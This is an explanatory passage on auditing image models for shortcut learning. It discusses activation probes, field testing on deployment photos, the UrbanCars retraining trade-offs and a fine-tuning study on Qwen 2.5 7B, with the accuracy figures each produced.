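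If an auditor has access to the model's activations, she can transfer a probe for grass from the weak model to the strong one. But a probe can succeed on a feature that the model no longer uses, so she also has to check it by intervention on balanced pictures. If the probe comes from a sparse autoencoder and doesn't find the feature, the autoencoder may have missed a feature that the model has.

The remaining option is to test the model on new pictures from the place where people will use it. This test does not require a list, so it can catch a failure nobody has thought of. However, the auditor has to pay for labels, and rare combinations require a large sample. If two cues mislead together in 0.25 per cent of the zoo's photographs, a sample of 10,000 will contain about 25 of them. Errors on those 25 would barely change the overall average, and she could not identify the cause from a fall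 in accuracy alone. She would also have to repeat the test if the zoo moved its animals or changed its cameras.

Fixing one shortcut that an audit finds can make another worse. On UrbanCars, Li and colleagues retrained a model on equal numbers of pictures from each combination of car and background. This removed the drop in accuracy caused by unusual backgrounds, but the drop caused by unusual objects rose from 11 to 36 points. The auditor therefore has to retest for every shortcut on the list after each repair. Li and colleagues' own method gives a network several final layers, each trained to cope with one kind of cue, and learns which to use for a given picture. It reduced the drop when both cues were misleading from 69 points to 6 and barely lowered ordinary accuracy, but it works only for shortcuts already identified.

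To try to correct shortcuts that were missing from the list, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on generated pictures for some of their 124 shortcuts and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the original examples of the unseen shortcuts rose from 35 to 78 per cent, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81 to 67 per cent. When they mixed ordinary questions into the training data, accuracy was 65 per cent on the unseen shortcuts and 74 per cent on ordinary questions. They suggest that the model had learned to pay more attention to the whole scene. It may also have learned to distrust the most obvious answer, which would make it more accurate on misleading pictures but less accurate on ordinary ones.
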